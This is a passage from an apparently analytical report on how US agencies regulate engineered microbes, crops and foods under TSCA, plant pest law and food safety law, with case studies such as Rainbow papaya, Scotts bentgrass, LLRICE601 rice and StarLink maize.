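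No court had decided the question when they wrote, and none seems to have directly tested EPA's reading since. The reading would be more vulnerable to challenge today because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. EPA could answer that when Congress amended TSCA in 2016, the agency had been reviewing microbes for almost thirty years, and Congress did not change the definition. But the reading has lasted mainly because nobody with enough at stake has challenged it, so its survival is little evidence of whether another agency could stretch another statute as far.

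### From how a microbe is made to where its genes come from

Even if a microbe counted as a chemical, EPA still had to decide which microbes were new. Its 1984 proposal used a process-based test, under which a microbe was new if it was made by recombinant DNA, cell fusion or another technique that created new genetic material.

In June 1986 EPA narrowed this to "intergeneric" microbes, made by deliberately combining genetic material from different genera (the level of biological classification just above species). Hoffmann (1989), in *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution*, explains that a microbe did not count as new if someone deleted or rearranged its own genes or added genes from the same genus. Nor did it count as new if they added well-understood stretches of DNA from another genus that only turn genes up or down.

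Ice-minus bacteria, the most controversial microbes in the country, had a gene removed but none added, so they would have counted as naturally occurring under TSCA. EPA reviewed them only because they were a pesticide.

TSCA's exemption for small research quantities, which had already limited the law's use in 1977, took longer to fix. The exemption makes sense for most chemicals, but a small quantity of living bacteria can multiply into a large one. EPA announced in 1986 that it would close the exemption for engineered microbes, but by November 1989 it had issued no rule and was asking companies to comply voluntarily. Representative Fuqua had introduced a bill in 1986 to require a permit for any use of an engineered organism in commerce or the environment, but it made little progress. EPA issued the final rule in 1997, eleven years after announcing the policy.

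### What the 1997 rule requires

EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology* (1997) requires a company to notify EPA before making or importing a microbe commercially if the microbe is intergeneric, is absent from EPA's inventory of existing substances, and is intended for a use that no other law covers. Research counts as commercial if a company pays for any of it or if the researcher hopes to profit from it, so the rule does not cover a purely academic release.

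What happens next depends on the risk that EPA expects:

| Activity | What the developer must do | When it may begin |
|---|---|---|
| General commercial production or import | File a full notice, called a Microbial Commercial Activity Notice | After a 90-day review, which EPA can extend |
| Research release outdoors | File a shorter application | When EPA approves, normally within 60 days |
| Production with a listed host microbe and modified containment | File a short notice describing the containment | When EPA approves, within a 45-day review |
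| Production with a listed host microbe and standard containment | Tell EPA and keep records | Ten days later, without waiting for approval |
| Research in a contained facility | Keep records, or nothing if NIH's guidelines are binding | At once |

Another exemption covers field tests of up to ten acres with either of two nitrogen-fixing soil bacteria, if the added DNA and the containment meet certain conditions.

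EPA can limit or prohibit production if it has enough information to conclude that a microbe will pose an unreasonable risk. If the microbe may pose such a risk but EPA has too little information to judge, it can ban production until better data exist or negotiate an order that lets the company proceed under restrictions.

These powers were weaker than FDA's over drugs. The company had to hand over the safety data it had, but it did not have to prove that the microbe was safe, and it could start if EPA did not act in time. Schiffbauer had also pointed out in 1985 that once a substance joins the inventory, anyone can make it in any quantity and for any purpose without telling EPA, unless the agency has written a rule about significant new uses. He thought this could be "a major loophole" for living things.

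### Two bacteria that do the same job

Suppose a company wants to help alfalfa grow with less fertilizer. It starts with *Rhizobium meliloti*, a bacterium that lives on alfalfa roots and turns nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The company makes two versions. The first gets an extra nitrogen-fixing gene from another strain of the same species. The second gets the equivalent gene from *Bradyrhizobium japonicum*, which fixes nitrogen on soybean roots but belongs to a different genus. Both versions help alfalfa equally well.

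Under TSCA, EPA treats the first version as naturally occurring. The company can test it on a thousand acres and then sell it without notifying EPA, though another agency's rules might still apply. The second version is a new chemical substance. A test on ten acres or less might qualify for the exemption, but a larger one would need EPA's approval, and the company would have to file a full notice at least 90 days before producing the microbe for sale. EPA would still treat the two versions differently even if the first turned out to spread much faster.

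Critics have attacked the line from both sides. Fogleman objected that it let many microbes skip detailed review before ecologists had the data to show this was safe. A genus can also contain very different species. *Bacillus* includes both the anthrax bacterium and a harmless species that companies use to make enzymes, so moving a gene between them does not cross the line, although other federal rules govern work with anthrax.

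Other critics thought the rule covered too much. Hoffmann quotes a 1987 report by the National Academy of Sciences that found no evidence of "unique hazards" in moving genes between unrelated organisms. An opponent quoted by BioWorld called it "just bad science" to accept mutations caused by chemicals or radiation but not those made with recombinant DNA.

EPA conceded that taxonomy was an imperfect guide. Biologists sometimes move a species to another genus, and some microbes have closer relatives outside their genus than within it. But distant relatives share fewer traits, so combining their genes is more likely to produce something unfamiliar. Companies could also quickly tell whether the rule applied by looking up a genus in the scientific literature. Of the 17 comments EPA received on the subject, 13 at least partly supported the test and four strongly opposed it.

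The reply is valid but incomplete. A test based directly on risk would have required EPA to assess a microbe before deciding whether it needed assessment. But the genus line measures unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger, and a developer who knows exactly where the line is can design a product to stay on the unregulated side.

### Few notices and little evidence of harm

BioTechnica International filed the first TSCA notice for an engineered microbe in February 1987, for a bacterium much like those in the example. EPA took thirteen months to clear a field test in Wisconsin. Hoffmann reports that companies had filed sixteen notices for biotechnology products by May 1988. EPA had let seven proceed with restrictions and refused none.

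For decades, companies filed few microbial notices. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 111 full microbial notices up to that date, compared with more than 40,000 ordinary notices for new chemicals. Companies filed three of the microbial notices in fiscal year 2010 and 34 in 2015.

No well-known case of harm has come from a microbe that EPA cleared under TSCA. This is mildly reassuring about the reviewed microbes but is much weaker evidence about the rule, because many reviewed microbes never leave closed tanks, and microbes outside the definition generate no notices that could be used to count problems.

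Under the 2016 amendments to TSCA, EPA must make a finding on every new substance, without weighing costs, before production can begin. A company can no longer start simply because EPA ran out of time. In its determination on microbial notice J-18, for example, EPA found that a microbe was not likely to present an unreasonable risk. This change, which required new legislation from Congress, brings TSCA closer to premarket approval.

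The amendments kept the intergeneric test. EPA's current definition, in its *TSCA Biotechnology Regulations*, also includes microbes made with synthetic DNA that does not come from the same genus. But the agency has been slow to update the details. In 2012 it proposed adding two microbes to the list of hosts that qualify for the lighter procedures, and it did not finish the rule until March 2020.

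In January 2026 papers, NSCEB staff call the intergeneric test outdated and too broad, because microbes exchange DNA in nature. They want Congress to tell EPA to regulate by plausible risk, with little oversight for familiar strains and the closest scrutiny for new kinds of microbes, such as those with synthetic genomes. For microbes kept in tanks, they propose fairly modest changes, such as a standard form and letting one notice cover more strains of a similar kind. Some developers told the staff that the notices work well and that EPA often responds quickly.

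They criticize the rules for outdoor use much more harshly. They write that the only engineered microbes EPA has approved for environmental release are pesticides. BioTechnica's 1988 field test is an exception, but companies still have few commercial examples to follow. Developers also told the staff that methods for assessing chemicals can be poorly suited to organisms that reproduce and evolve. Some developers now keep their work indoors or take it abroad, including projects on microbes that could clean up polluted soil or recover metals from mining waste.

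## Engineered crops under plant pest law

American farmers plant engineered seed on more than 90% of their maize, soybean and cotton acreage, mostly varieties that survive weedkillers or poison insects. APHIS controls the outdoor testing of such crops under laws that Congress passed to stop the spread of insects, fungi and plant diseases. Because crops like maize are not pests themselves, the agency's authority over them depended on how scientists made the early engineered varieties. It began to lose that authority once scientists had other methods.

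### How a crop came to count as a pest

In 1986 APHIS relied on the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912 and the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957, which Congress merged into the Plant Protection Act in 2000. The newer Act defines a plant pest as an organism that can directly or indirectly harm plants or cause disease in them. Its list includes bacteria, fungi, viruses, animals and parasitic plants, but not nonparasitic plants.

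The soil bacterium *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* clearly fits the definition, because it causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its DNA into their cells. In the early 1980s biologists learned to remove the tumour-causing genes, put a useful gene in their place and let the bacterium carry it into a crop. Many early crops also contained a short piece of DNA from a cauliflower virus, which kept the added gene switched on. Neither the bacterium nor the viral DNA made the resulting crops sick or infectious.

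Under APHIS's 1987 regulations, an engineered organism was a "regulated article" if the inserted DNA came from a plant pest, was put into one, or was carried in by one, or if the agency had reason to believe the result was a pest. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), this covered most engineered plants of the time, because the predominant technique used material from plant pests. APHIS's lawyers told the court that the rules had presumed "plant pest risk, until proven otherwise".

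This stretched the mandate but was defensible in 1987, when hardly anyone had grown such plants outdoors. The weakness was that the presumption depended on a laboratory technique that scientists were free to stop using.

### From field test to open sale

A developer needs APHIS's authorization to import a regulated article, move it between states or plant it outdoors. If the developer applies for a permit, APHIS sets conditions to keep the plant from spreading. In 1993 the agency added a quicker route called notification, under which developers of certain crops agree to meet preset standards. It later decided that some plants needed more oversight. APHIS's *Introductions of Plants Genetically Engineered To Produce Industrial Compounds* (2005) confirmed a 2003 change that required full permits for crops that make industrial chemicals.

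To sell seed without these restrictions, the developer petitions for "nonregulated status" and submits data comparing the crop with an unmodified equivalent. APHIS publishes the petition for comment and assesses whether the crop is likely to pose a greater plant pest risk than the equivalent. If the agency finds that the crop is not a pest, it must grant the petition and loses its power over the crop, as the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains. A developer who doubts that the rules apply can send an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry.

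Until a petition succeeds, the system works much like premarket approval, because the developer has to show that the crop is not a pest risk. APHIS must either keep full control of the crop or give it up entirely, so once it grants the petition, it cannot require farmers to keep the crop away from a neighbour's field or ask the company to monitor it.

### Rainbow papaya

The system worked well for Hawaii's papayas, which a virus was destroying. Papaya ringspot virus reached Puna, the district that grew nearly all of the state's papayas, in 1992. Dennis Gonsalves, a plant pathologist at Cornell University, and his colleagues had already given papaya trees a gene for the virus's outer coat, which made the trees resistant to it. They began a small field trial on Oahu in 1992 and a larger one in Puna in 1995. In the Puna trial, the engineered trees stayed healthy while ordinary trees beside them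 sickened.

The papaya was a regulated article because the gene came from a plant virus. APHIS deregulated it in September 1996, EPA and FDA completed their reviews in 1997, and growers received seed of the new variety, Rainbow, in May 1998. Puna's harvest had fallen from 53 million pounds in 1992 to 26 million in 1998, but recovered to about 40 million by 2001.

Plant pest law suited this crop unusually well. The added DNA came from a virus that attacks papaya, so it was sensible to ask whether it might create a new plant disease. The developers, public researchers without a large company's budget, still got through review by three agencies. Growers received the first seed six years after the first field trial, but much of that time went into testing and breeding the trees.

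### Two grasses and a mushroom

Suppose a company wants a lawn grass that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, so that homeowners can spray a whole lawn and kill only the weeds. It makes two versions. The first gets a resistance gene from a strain of *Agrobacterium*. The second gets a gene with the same effect from thale cress, a small relative of mustard, shot into the grass cells on tiny metal particles. Both grasses survive the same spray, and the wind carries pollen from both. The company needs APHIS's authorization for every outdoor trial of the first grass, and then a successful petition, but it can plant and sell the second without consulting APHIS.

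The Scotts Company developed two glyphosate-tolerant grasses, and APHIS regulated only the one that contained plant pest DNA. That grass, a creeping bentgrass for golf courses developed with Monsanto, contained DNA from *Agrobacterium* and a plant virus. Scotts then made a Kentucky bluegrass without any plant pest DNA and wrote to APHIS in September 2010 that the plant pest rules did not cover it. APHIS agreed on July 1, 2011. Tom Vilsack, the Secretary of Agriculture, urged Scotts to work with growers who feared contamination, but he could not require it to under those rules.

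Gene editing widened the gap. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, made a white button mushroom that browns more slowly by disabling one of its genes with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The edit left no foreign DNA in the mushroom. On April 13, 2016, APHIS wrote to Yang that it would not regulate the mushroom.

Few people would want a long federal review of a mushroom that stays white. The bluegrass was a harder case, since a perennial grass that spreads on its own and resists the most widely used weedkiller could become a serious nuisance. But the plant pest rules treated both the same way, because coverage depended on where the DNA came from. As with the genus test for microbes, a developer who understood the rules could design a product to fall outside them.

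### Crops that got away

APHIS also had trouble containing crops that it clearly did regulate. In 2002 Scotts planted about 400 acres of its engineered bentgrass near Madras, in central Oregon. EPA scientists later found that its pollen had fertilized other bentgrass up to 13 miles away, and windstorms in August 2003 scattered seed from the harvest. In November 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a civil penalty of $500,000, the most the law allowed. In 2010 the grass turned up along irrigation canals in eastern Oregon, across the border from another planting in Idaho. It was hard to remove because it resisted glyphosate, the herbicide usually used to clear those canals.

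Scotts gave up its plans to sell the grass and promised to help control it. APHIS still granted the grass nonregulated status in January 2017 because it had concluded that the grass was not a plant pest. Farmers and irrigation districts objected that they would be left with the cost of controlling it, but APHIS based its decision on plant pest risk, which did not include that cost.

The rice contamination was far more expensive. On August 18, 2006, USDA announced that traces of LLRICE601, Bayer's engineered herbicide-tolerant rice, had entered the country's supply of long-grain rice. Field tests of it had ended in 2001, and no one had sought approval to sell it. FDA saw no danger in eating it, but Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the European Union demanded testing, and prices fell. APHIS deregulated the rice in November 2006, while it was still investigating the contamination.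 After more than a year, it could not establish how the rice had escaped and took no enforcement action. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle claims by about 11,000 farmers.

That settlement was 1,500 times the bentgrass penalty and came from private lawsuits under ordinary liability law. Existing law therefore protected farmers more than APHIS alone could. But farmers were paid only after they had suffered the loss and waited five years, and such a claim works best when the plaintiffs can prove whose crop caused the loss.

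USDA's inspector general had warned of weak oversight. An audit in 2005 found that APHIS lacked basic information about the field tests it had authorized, including where some were and what happened to the plants afterwards. The inspector general made 28 recommendations, and a second audit in 2015 found that APHIS had still not carried out three of them. In the meantime, the agency published a list of lessons from the rice case, suggesting better records, plans for dealing with escapes, and minimum distances between test plots and nearby fields. Congress directed USDA in 2008 to act on the issues in that list, but largely let the department decide how.

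### Harms that plant pest law does not cover

A lawsuit over alfalfa tested the limits of the statute. Monsanto had developed a glyphosate-tolerant variety, and bees carry alfalfa pollen between fields. Farmers who sold organic or conventional alfalfa feared that cross-pollination would make their crop unsaleable to some buyers. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court held that these farmers could sue because the risk of cross-pollination would force them to pay for testing and precautions.

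APHIS then studied the alfalfa's environmental effects and considered restricting where farmers could grow it, but in January 2011 it deregulated the crop completely. The Center for Food Safety and others sued, arguing that APHIS should have accounted for cross-pollination and the extra herbicide farmers would use, which would encourage resistant weeds.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this in *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2013). It read the plant pest provisions as covering the kinds of injury that pests do to plants, such as disease or physical damage. Alfalfa that passes a gene to a neighbouring plant does not infect or feed on it, and other laws govern herbicide use. Once APHIS had concluded that the alfalfa was not a plant pest, the agency had no authority to keep regulating it. APHIS also did not have to consider partial restrictions or consult wildlife officials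 about endangered species, since neither could have changed a decision the statute required.

This is a persuasive reading of the words "plant pest", and it shows how little the term covered. APHIS had used the presence of pest DNA to bring a crop under review, but once the review began, it could act only on the risk of pest damage. It had no power to protect farmers from contamination, even though the contamination gave them a right to sue.

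### A broader power that APHIS left out

Congress had already given USDA a possible remedy in the Plant Protection Act of 2000, which lets the agency restrict noxious weeds. The act defines these as plants that can injure crops, livestock, irrigation, natural resources, public health or the environment, among other things. A glyphosate-resistant grass in an irrigation canal fits that definition much better than it fits "plant pest".

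But APHIS kept its weed rules separate from its rules for engineered organisms. The weed rules listed plants by botanical group, so APHIS would list an engineered plant only if it also listed the ordinary version. To restrict Scotts's bluegrass under the weed rules, it would have had to declare one of the country's most popular lawn grasses a federal noxious weed. In 2011 it turned down a petition to list the engineered bluegrass.

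The agency spent about fifteen years trying to combine the two powers. It announced the idea in January 2004 and published a proposal in 2008, which drew more than 88,000 comments. APHIS withdrew that proposal in 2015, saying it wanted an "open and robust policy dialogue". Under a second proposal, published in January 2017, APHIS would have reviewed engineered plants for weed risk but exempted those that a breeder could have produced by older methods. APHIS admitted in the proposal that reviewing plants only for pest risk was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks", and that some harmful plants might escape regulation entirely.

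The 2017 proposal attracted only 203 comments, but APHIS withdrew it that November, citing concerns that it would hinder innovation and create two inconsistent regulatory systems. Throughout this period, a statute allowed APHIS to conduct a broader review and auditors told the agency to use it, so the failure was more administrative than legal.

### The 2020 rule

Developers complained instead that APHIS reviewed too many harmless plants. USDA said in 2011 that an average petition took about three years. In a 2011 survey for the trade group CropLife International, the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. This was an industry survey, and it covered approvals by several agencies and countries, so APHIS accounted for only part of the regulatory cost. Still, costs this high favour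 large companies and crops with very high sales.

In May 2020 APHIS replaced its regulations with the SECURE rule. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* explains that the agency wanted to end a "regulate first, analyze later" approach. APHIS cited evidence that using a plant pest to engineer a plant does not by itself make the plant a pest risk.

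The rule dropped pest DNA as the trigger and looked at the plant's new trait. It exempted three groups:

- plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, such as the deletion of a stretch of DNA;
- plants whose combination of species, trait and biological mechanism APHIS had already found safe;
- plants that APHIS had earlier cleared through an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry.

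Other engineered plants went through a new screening review, and those that posed a plausible pest risk still needed permits. Under the rule, a plant's potential to become a noxious weed did not trigger regulation.

USDA reported that certain reviews under the new process took about 41 days on average and that small and medium-sized firms made up a substantial share of the applicants. This was a gain, though the average does not cover every plant. Crop developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, without asking APHIS for written confirmation, so the agency might never learn that the plant existed.

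Critics objected to both the exemptions and the secrecy. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, said that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now "escape any oversight", the Congressional Research Service reports. The National Grain and Feed Association, a trade group that is not hostile to biotechnology, warned that poor transparency could disrupt exports. Exporters need to know what is in a shipment if the buyer's country regulates a crop that the United States does not, and the rice episode had shown how expensive unexpected contents could be.

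### The ruling of December 2, 2024

Farm and environmental groups sued, and Judge James Donato of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on their main claims on December 2, 2024. The groups first argued that the Plant Protection Act obliged APHIS to include noxious weeds in its rules for engineered plants. Donato disagreed because the Act says that USDA "may" restrict weeds and "may" issue regulations, which leaves the agency discretion over how to use that power. He interpreted the statute himself, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation.

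APHIS lost because it had not explained how it used that discretion. In 2017 it had described specific defects in how it handled weed risk, and two audits had recommended a change. In the 2020 rule, the agency said only that it saw no basis for an overhaul and believed the weed regulations had "functioned well over the years". Donato held that ignoring problems APHIS had itself identified was arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for agency action taken without adequate reasons.

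Donato found a similar fault in the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could produce. APHIS had relied on a 1989 National Research Council report that described the risks of conventionally bred plants as manageable. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that nobody should simply assume those risks are acceptable, and the rule did not address that conclusion. He added that APHIS might still defend the exemption if it dealt with the evidence properly.

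The agency won several other points. Donato upheld the exemption for familiar combinations of plant and trait, and the decision not to require field test data for the new review. On both, APHIS had acknowledged contrary evidence and answered it using three decades of its own assessments. He also held that the rule did not violate Congress's 2008 instructions.

Even so, he cancelled the entire rule. APHIS had asked in one sentence for him to cancel only part of it, but had not explained how that could work for the error about weeds. The cancellation applied only from the date of the order, because developers had already used the exemptions for at least 99 new plants and Donato thought that undoing those decisions would cause chaos. APHIS (2024) confirmed that its earlier written determinations and active permits remained valid.

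Fredrickson had warned in 1977 that courts might reject rules that stretched old statutes. In this case, the court accepted that the statute was broad enough, but APHIS lost because its reasoning was inadequate. A dedicated statute would not have prevented that, because the requirement to give reasons applies to most federal rules. But an agency with a clear duty to review engineered crops might not have spent fifteen years deciding which of its existing powers to use, and it would have had fewer contradictory statements to explain.

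### Back to the rules of 1987

The ruling revived the regulations that APHIS had long tried to replace. According to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, APHIS restarted permits and "Am I Regulated?" inquiries on January 8, 2025, notifications on February 7 and petitions on March 3. In June 2025, the agency put the old text back into the Code of Federal Regulations (APHIS, 2025). A plant's regulatory status once again depends heavily on whether it contains DNA from a plant pest.

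APHIS has since worked on a narrower fix. On June 8, 2026, it sent the White House budget office an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has responded to public comments. The rule would exempt plants and microbes that EPA already regulates, products that USDA has previously deregulated, and some organisms common in laboratories, according to the government's description quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026).

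USDA is also considering a more radical change. In May 2026, its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked whether to keep separate rules for engineered organisms at all. It said that decades of reviews had revealed no materially different risks in engineered plants, and that the department wanted to make sure APHIS stayed within its statutory authority. One option is to use the general plant pest regulations, which would probably leave most engineered crops with no APHIS review, since ordinary crops are not pests. WSSA's *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment on the Weed Science Society of America's website, urged APHIS to keep the separate rules, arguing that the general ones lacked a comparable scientific framework and that a hasty switch could harm trade and public trust.

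Congress could settle the question by writing a clearer mandate. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed that as an option, along with closer oversight of APHIS's next steps.

Meanwhile, APHIS is still processing the old petitions. *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the agency deregulated an American chestnut that resists the blight which killed billions of the trees in the twentieth century. APHIS had first asked for public comments on the tree in 2020. Part of the delay arose because its developers discovered in 2023 that they had been testing a different line from the one in their petition. The chestnut's protective gene comes from wheat, but the tree was a regulated article because *Agrobacterium* was used to insert it. Its developers want it to spread through wild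 forests, yet the legal test for its release was whether it was a plant pest. In November APHIS began taking comments on a petition for an engineered maize, according to *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026).

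## Food from engineered crops under food safety law

APHIS assesses whether an engineered crop could damage other plants, while FDA handles most questions about whether people can safely eat it. Under food safety law, companies can sell ordinary food without prior approval, but food additives need FDA's approval before sale. In 1992 FDA interpreted the law so that very few engineered crops would need that approval, and it invited developers to submit their safety data voluntarily. Nearly all of them seem to have done so, which makes food the best test of whether voluntary review can replace a legal duty.

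### How a gene can be a food additive

Under amendments that Congress passed in 1958, a food additive is roughly any substance that becomes part of a food or changes its characteristics. A company must prove to FDA that an additive is safe before using it. But the definition excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). A company can decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS and start selling it without telling FDA, which can object only if it learns about the ingredient.

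FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) restates how the 1992 policy applied these rules to plants. When a developer adds a gene to maize, the possible additives are the DNA itself and whatever the plant makes with it, usually a protein. Every plant and animal that people eat contains DNA, so FDA presumed the added DNA was GRAS. It presumed the same of a new protein if similar ones were already common in food at comparable levels. A very unfamiliar protein might need a full additive petition. FDA's example was an intensely sweet protein taken from a plant that nobody eats and added to fruit.

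Calgene petitioned FDA before selling its slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato, the first engineered whole food on the American market. The company had added a gene for an enzyme that protects cells from two antibiotics, which helped its scientists pick out the plant cells they had successfully altered. FDA had never evaluated such an enzyme in food. It approved the petition in May 1994, and very few developers have filed one since.

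FDA was right that DNA is safe to eat, but hardly anyone disputed that. The more serious worry was that developers could not control where a new gene landed in the plant's DNA. It might disrupt another gene and raise the level of a natural toxin. FDA itself described this problem in 2001 and gave an example. Scientists had altered a rice to contain less of one protein, and it turned out to contain more of another. The presumption about added substances did not cover such unintended changes, so FDA had to rely on its general power over harmful food.

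### What FDA can and cannot compel

Under that general power, FDA can have harmful food seized, ask a court to stop its sale, and seek criminal prosecution of those responsible. It can also require a petition for an additive that is not generally recognized as safe, and require a label to disclose a new allergen or a major change in composition. But it cannot make a developer consult it about an engineered crop, or keep the crop off the market until it has finished reviewing the data.

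The voluntary consultation is meant to fill that gap. FDA (1996) set out the procedure in guidance that binds neither the agency nor the public. According to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, a developer may meet officials early to discuss what data they would want. The developer later submits a summary of its safety assessment. FDA reviews it for unresolved questions, such as whether the plant contains a new toxin or allergen, but does not approve the food. The consultation ends with a letter stating that FDA has no further questions and reminding the developer that it is still legally responsible for the food.

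Safety depends heavily on the developer, as the case of one soybean shows. A company added a gene from the Brazil nut to make soybeans more nutritious for animals. Its own tests then showed that people allergic to Brazil nuts also reacted to the soybeans, and it never sold them. FDA later wrote that it would probably have treated the soybean as illegally labelled if the label did not disclose the allergen, and possibly as too dangerous to sell even with a label. The law was therefore strong enough to stop the product once FDA knew about the allergen, but the 1992 policy did not require companies to report such a result before going to market.

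### Why FDA won in court

The Alliance for Bio-Integrity, a coalition that included scientists and religious leaders, sued to overturn the policy. By then companies had put at least thirty-six engineered foods on sale. In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala*, a federal district judge in Washington ruled for FDA on every count (Kollar-Kotelly, 2000).

The plaintiffs first objected that FDA had taken no formal public comment and done no environmental study. Kollar-Kotelly held that FDA did not need public comment because the policy was not a binding rule, only a presumption that FDA could abandon for any particular food. She held that it did not need an environmental study because a decision to leave something unregulated is not the kind of federal action that requires one. FDA won these points largely because it had required so little, and a mandatory review would have been easier to challenge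 in court.

The plaintiffs had a better argument about the words "generally recognized". Under FDA's standard, a severe conflict among experts rules out general recognition, and the agency's files contained objections from its own scientists. The head of a toxicology group had warned that engineered plants could contain high levels of toxins, and others wanted FDA to review the foods before sale. FDA said that the plaintiffs had selected a few comments from a record of 44,000 pages, and that the final policy had addressed them. Kollar-Kotelly ruled that comments from lower-level officials did not invalidate the agency's decision, and she declined to consider statements by outside scientists that were not in the record.

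The judge found that FDA's presumption was reasonable, not that the foods were safe. She deferred to the agency on the science and, under *Chevron*, on the meaning of the statute. A judge today would probably still defer on the science, but *Chevron* has been overruled, so the decision protects the policy less than it once did.

The plaintiffs argued that engineered foods should be labelled because many shoppers wanted to know which foods were engineered. The Act requires labels to reveal "material" facts, and FDA maintained that consumer interest alone does not make a fact material. Kollar-Kotelly accepted this and doubted that FDA had the power to require a label for that reason. She wrote that FDA could not exceed the powers Congress had given it, so the religious objectors' complaint was "probably better directed at Congress".

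### The mandatory notice that FDA never adopted

In January 2001, less than four months after successfully defending its voluntary policy in court, FDA proposed requiring developers to submit safety data at least 120 days before selling food from an engineered plant. Developers would still not have needed approval.

After holding three public meetings and receiving more than 35,000 comments, FDA concluded that nobody had produced new scientific reasons to doubt the safety of the foods on sale. The change came instead from people's worries that companies might stop consulting, and that the public learned of each consultation only when it was over. FDA was also concerned about future products. Its first 45 or so consultations had covered only eleven crops and nine general kinds of modification, mostly traits that helped farmers. Developers were now working on changes to the food itself, and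 more of those developers might be abroad.

FDA based the proposal on its general power to issue regulations for the "efficient enforcement" of the Act. The proposal also departed from product-based regulation, because it covered plants made with recombinant DNA but not those made by other methods that can cause similar accidental changes. FDA reasoned that breeders had decades of experience discarding bad plants made by the older methods, and that recombinant DNA was more likely to put unfamiliar substances into food.

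FDA never finalized the rule. GAO reported that by July 2008 the agency believed voluntary notice was sufficient. CSPI, a consumer group, had already reported in *Rule on genetically engineered food stalled at FDA* that Monsanto might inadvertently have marketed an engineered canola without consulting FDA. That would have broken the proposed rule but was legal without it.

### StarLink

The most expensive failure in engineered food involved a crop that did need approval. StarLink maize made its own insecticide, Cry9C, a protein from a soil bacterium. EPA regulates pesticides that plants make and sets the amount allowed in food, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*. FDA's presumption therefore did not apply to Cry9C, and the company needed EPA's approval before selling the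 seed.

EPA's scientists noticed that Cry9C withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestion, as many food allergens do, but they could not tell whether it was an allergen. In 1998 EPA approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses such as ethanol, but not for human food. Aventis CropScience, which later owned the product, was responsible for making sure farmers kept it separate.

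Keeping StarLink maize out of human food was very hard. Maize pollen blows into neighbouring fields, and grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms. Some growers later said nobody had told them about the restriction. In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells from a grocery store. Kraft, which sold the shells under the Taco Bell name, recalled them within days, and other companies later recalled about 300 products. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than half of one percent of US maize acreage.

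Aventis gave up its registration that October. The recalls and trade disruption cost industry hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Issues in the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants and Animals* (2004). A $110 million settlement later went to farmers who had not grown StarLink but had lost money when maize prices fell. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from 28 people who had reported possible allergic reactions and found no antibodies to Cry9C. The test could not completely rule out an allergy, but nobody has documented harm to health.

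The failure was mostly in enforcement rather than in the law. The law made EPA's approval compulsory, and EPA used that power to bar a doubtful protein, Cry9C, from food. Because EPA had set no permitted level for Cry9C in food, any food containing it was illegal, and FDA could act without proving that it had hurt anyone. But EPA left Aventis to enforce the restriction, and no agency routinely checked whether the maize had reached food, so activists had to pay for the test that found it.

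EPA's conditions also had a smaller legal weakness. They applied to the company that held the approval, which was supposed to pass them on to farmers by contract. The elevators and millers who mixed the grain were not part of that arrangement and might not know they were handling StarLink. EPA could have foreseen this, since it knew how Americans store and ship maize. In March 2001 it announced that it would no longer approve such crops for feed alone. It needed no new statute to do so, which suggests that the original split approval was more a mistake of judgement than a gap in the law.

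Traces of crops from field trials can also reach the food supply by accident. In June 2006, FDA therefore invited developers to submit new proteins for an early safety check before large-scale testing. This check too is voluntary, and it covers only proteins that are not pesticides.

### The evidence on safety

The broadest American review of the health evidence is the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). Its committee examined about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

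The committee drew on several kinds of evidence because each was weak in a different way. It looked at chemical comparisons between engineered and ordinary crops, and at experiments that fed both to animals, though many of these used too few animals to detect a modest effect. It also looked at livestock health before and after engineered feed became common in the 1990s. These data covered a very large number of animals, but most of them lived short lives. The committee then compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered foods for nearly twenty years, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them. It found no differences in the trends for cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism or food allergies that pointed to engineered food as a cause.

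That comparison would probably reveal a large effect but could miss a small one, because the two populations differ in many other ways. The committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. It also warned that tests before sale could miss an allergen that people had never been exposed to, and it refused to generalize from existing crops to future ones.

The finding is good evidence that the foods were safe, but weaker evidence that FDA's system made them safe, because most of the crops had a few similar traits that were unlikely to be harmful in the first place. Nobody can say how many bad products the consultations prevented, since developers drop plants for many reasons, usually privately.

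### The one subject on which Congress legislated

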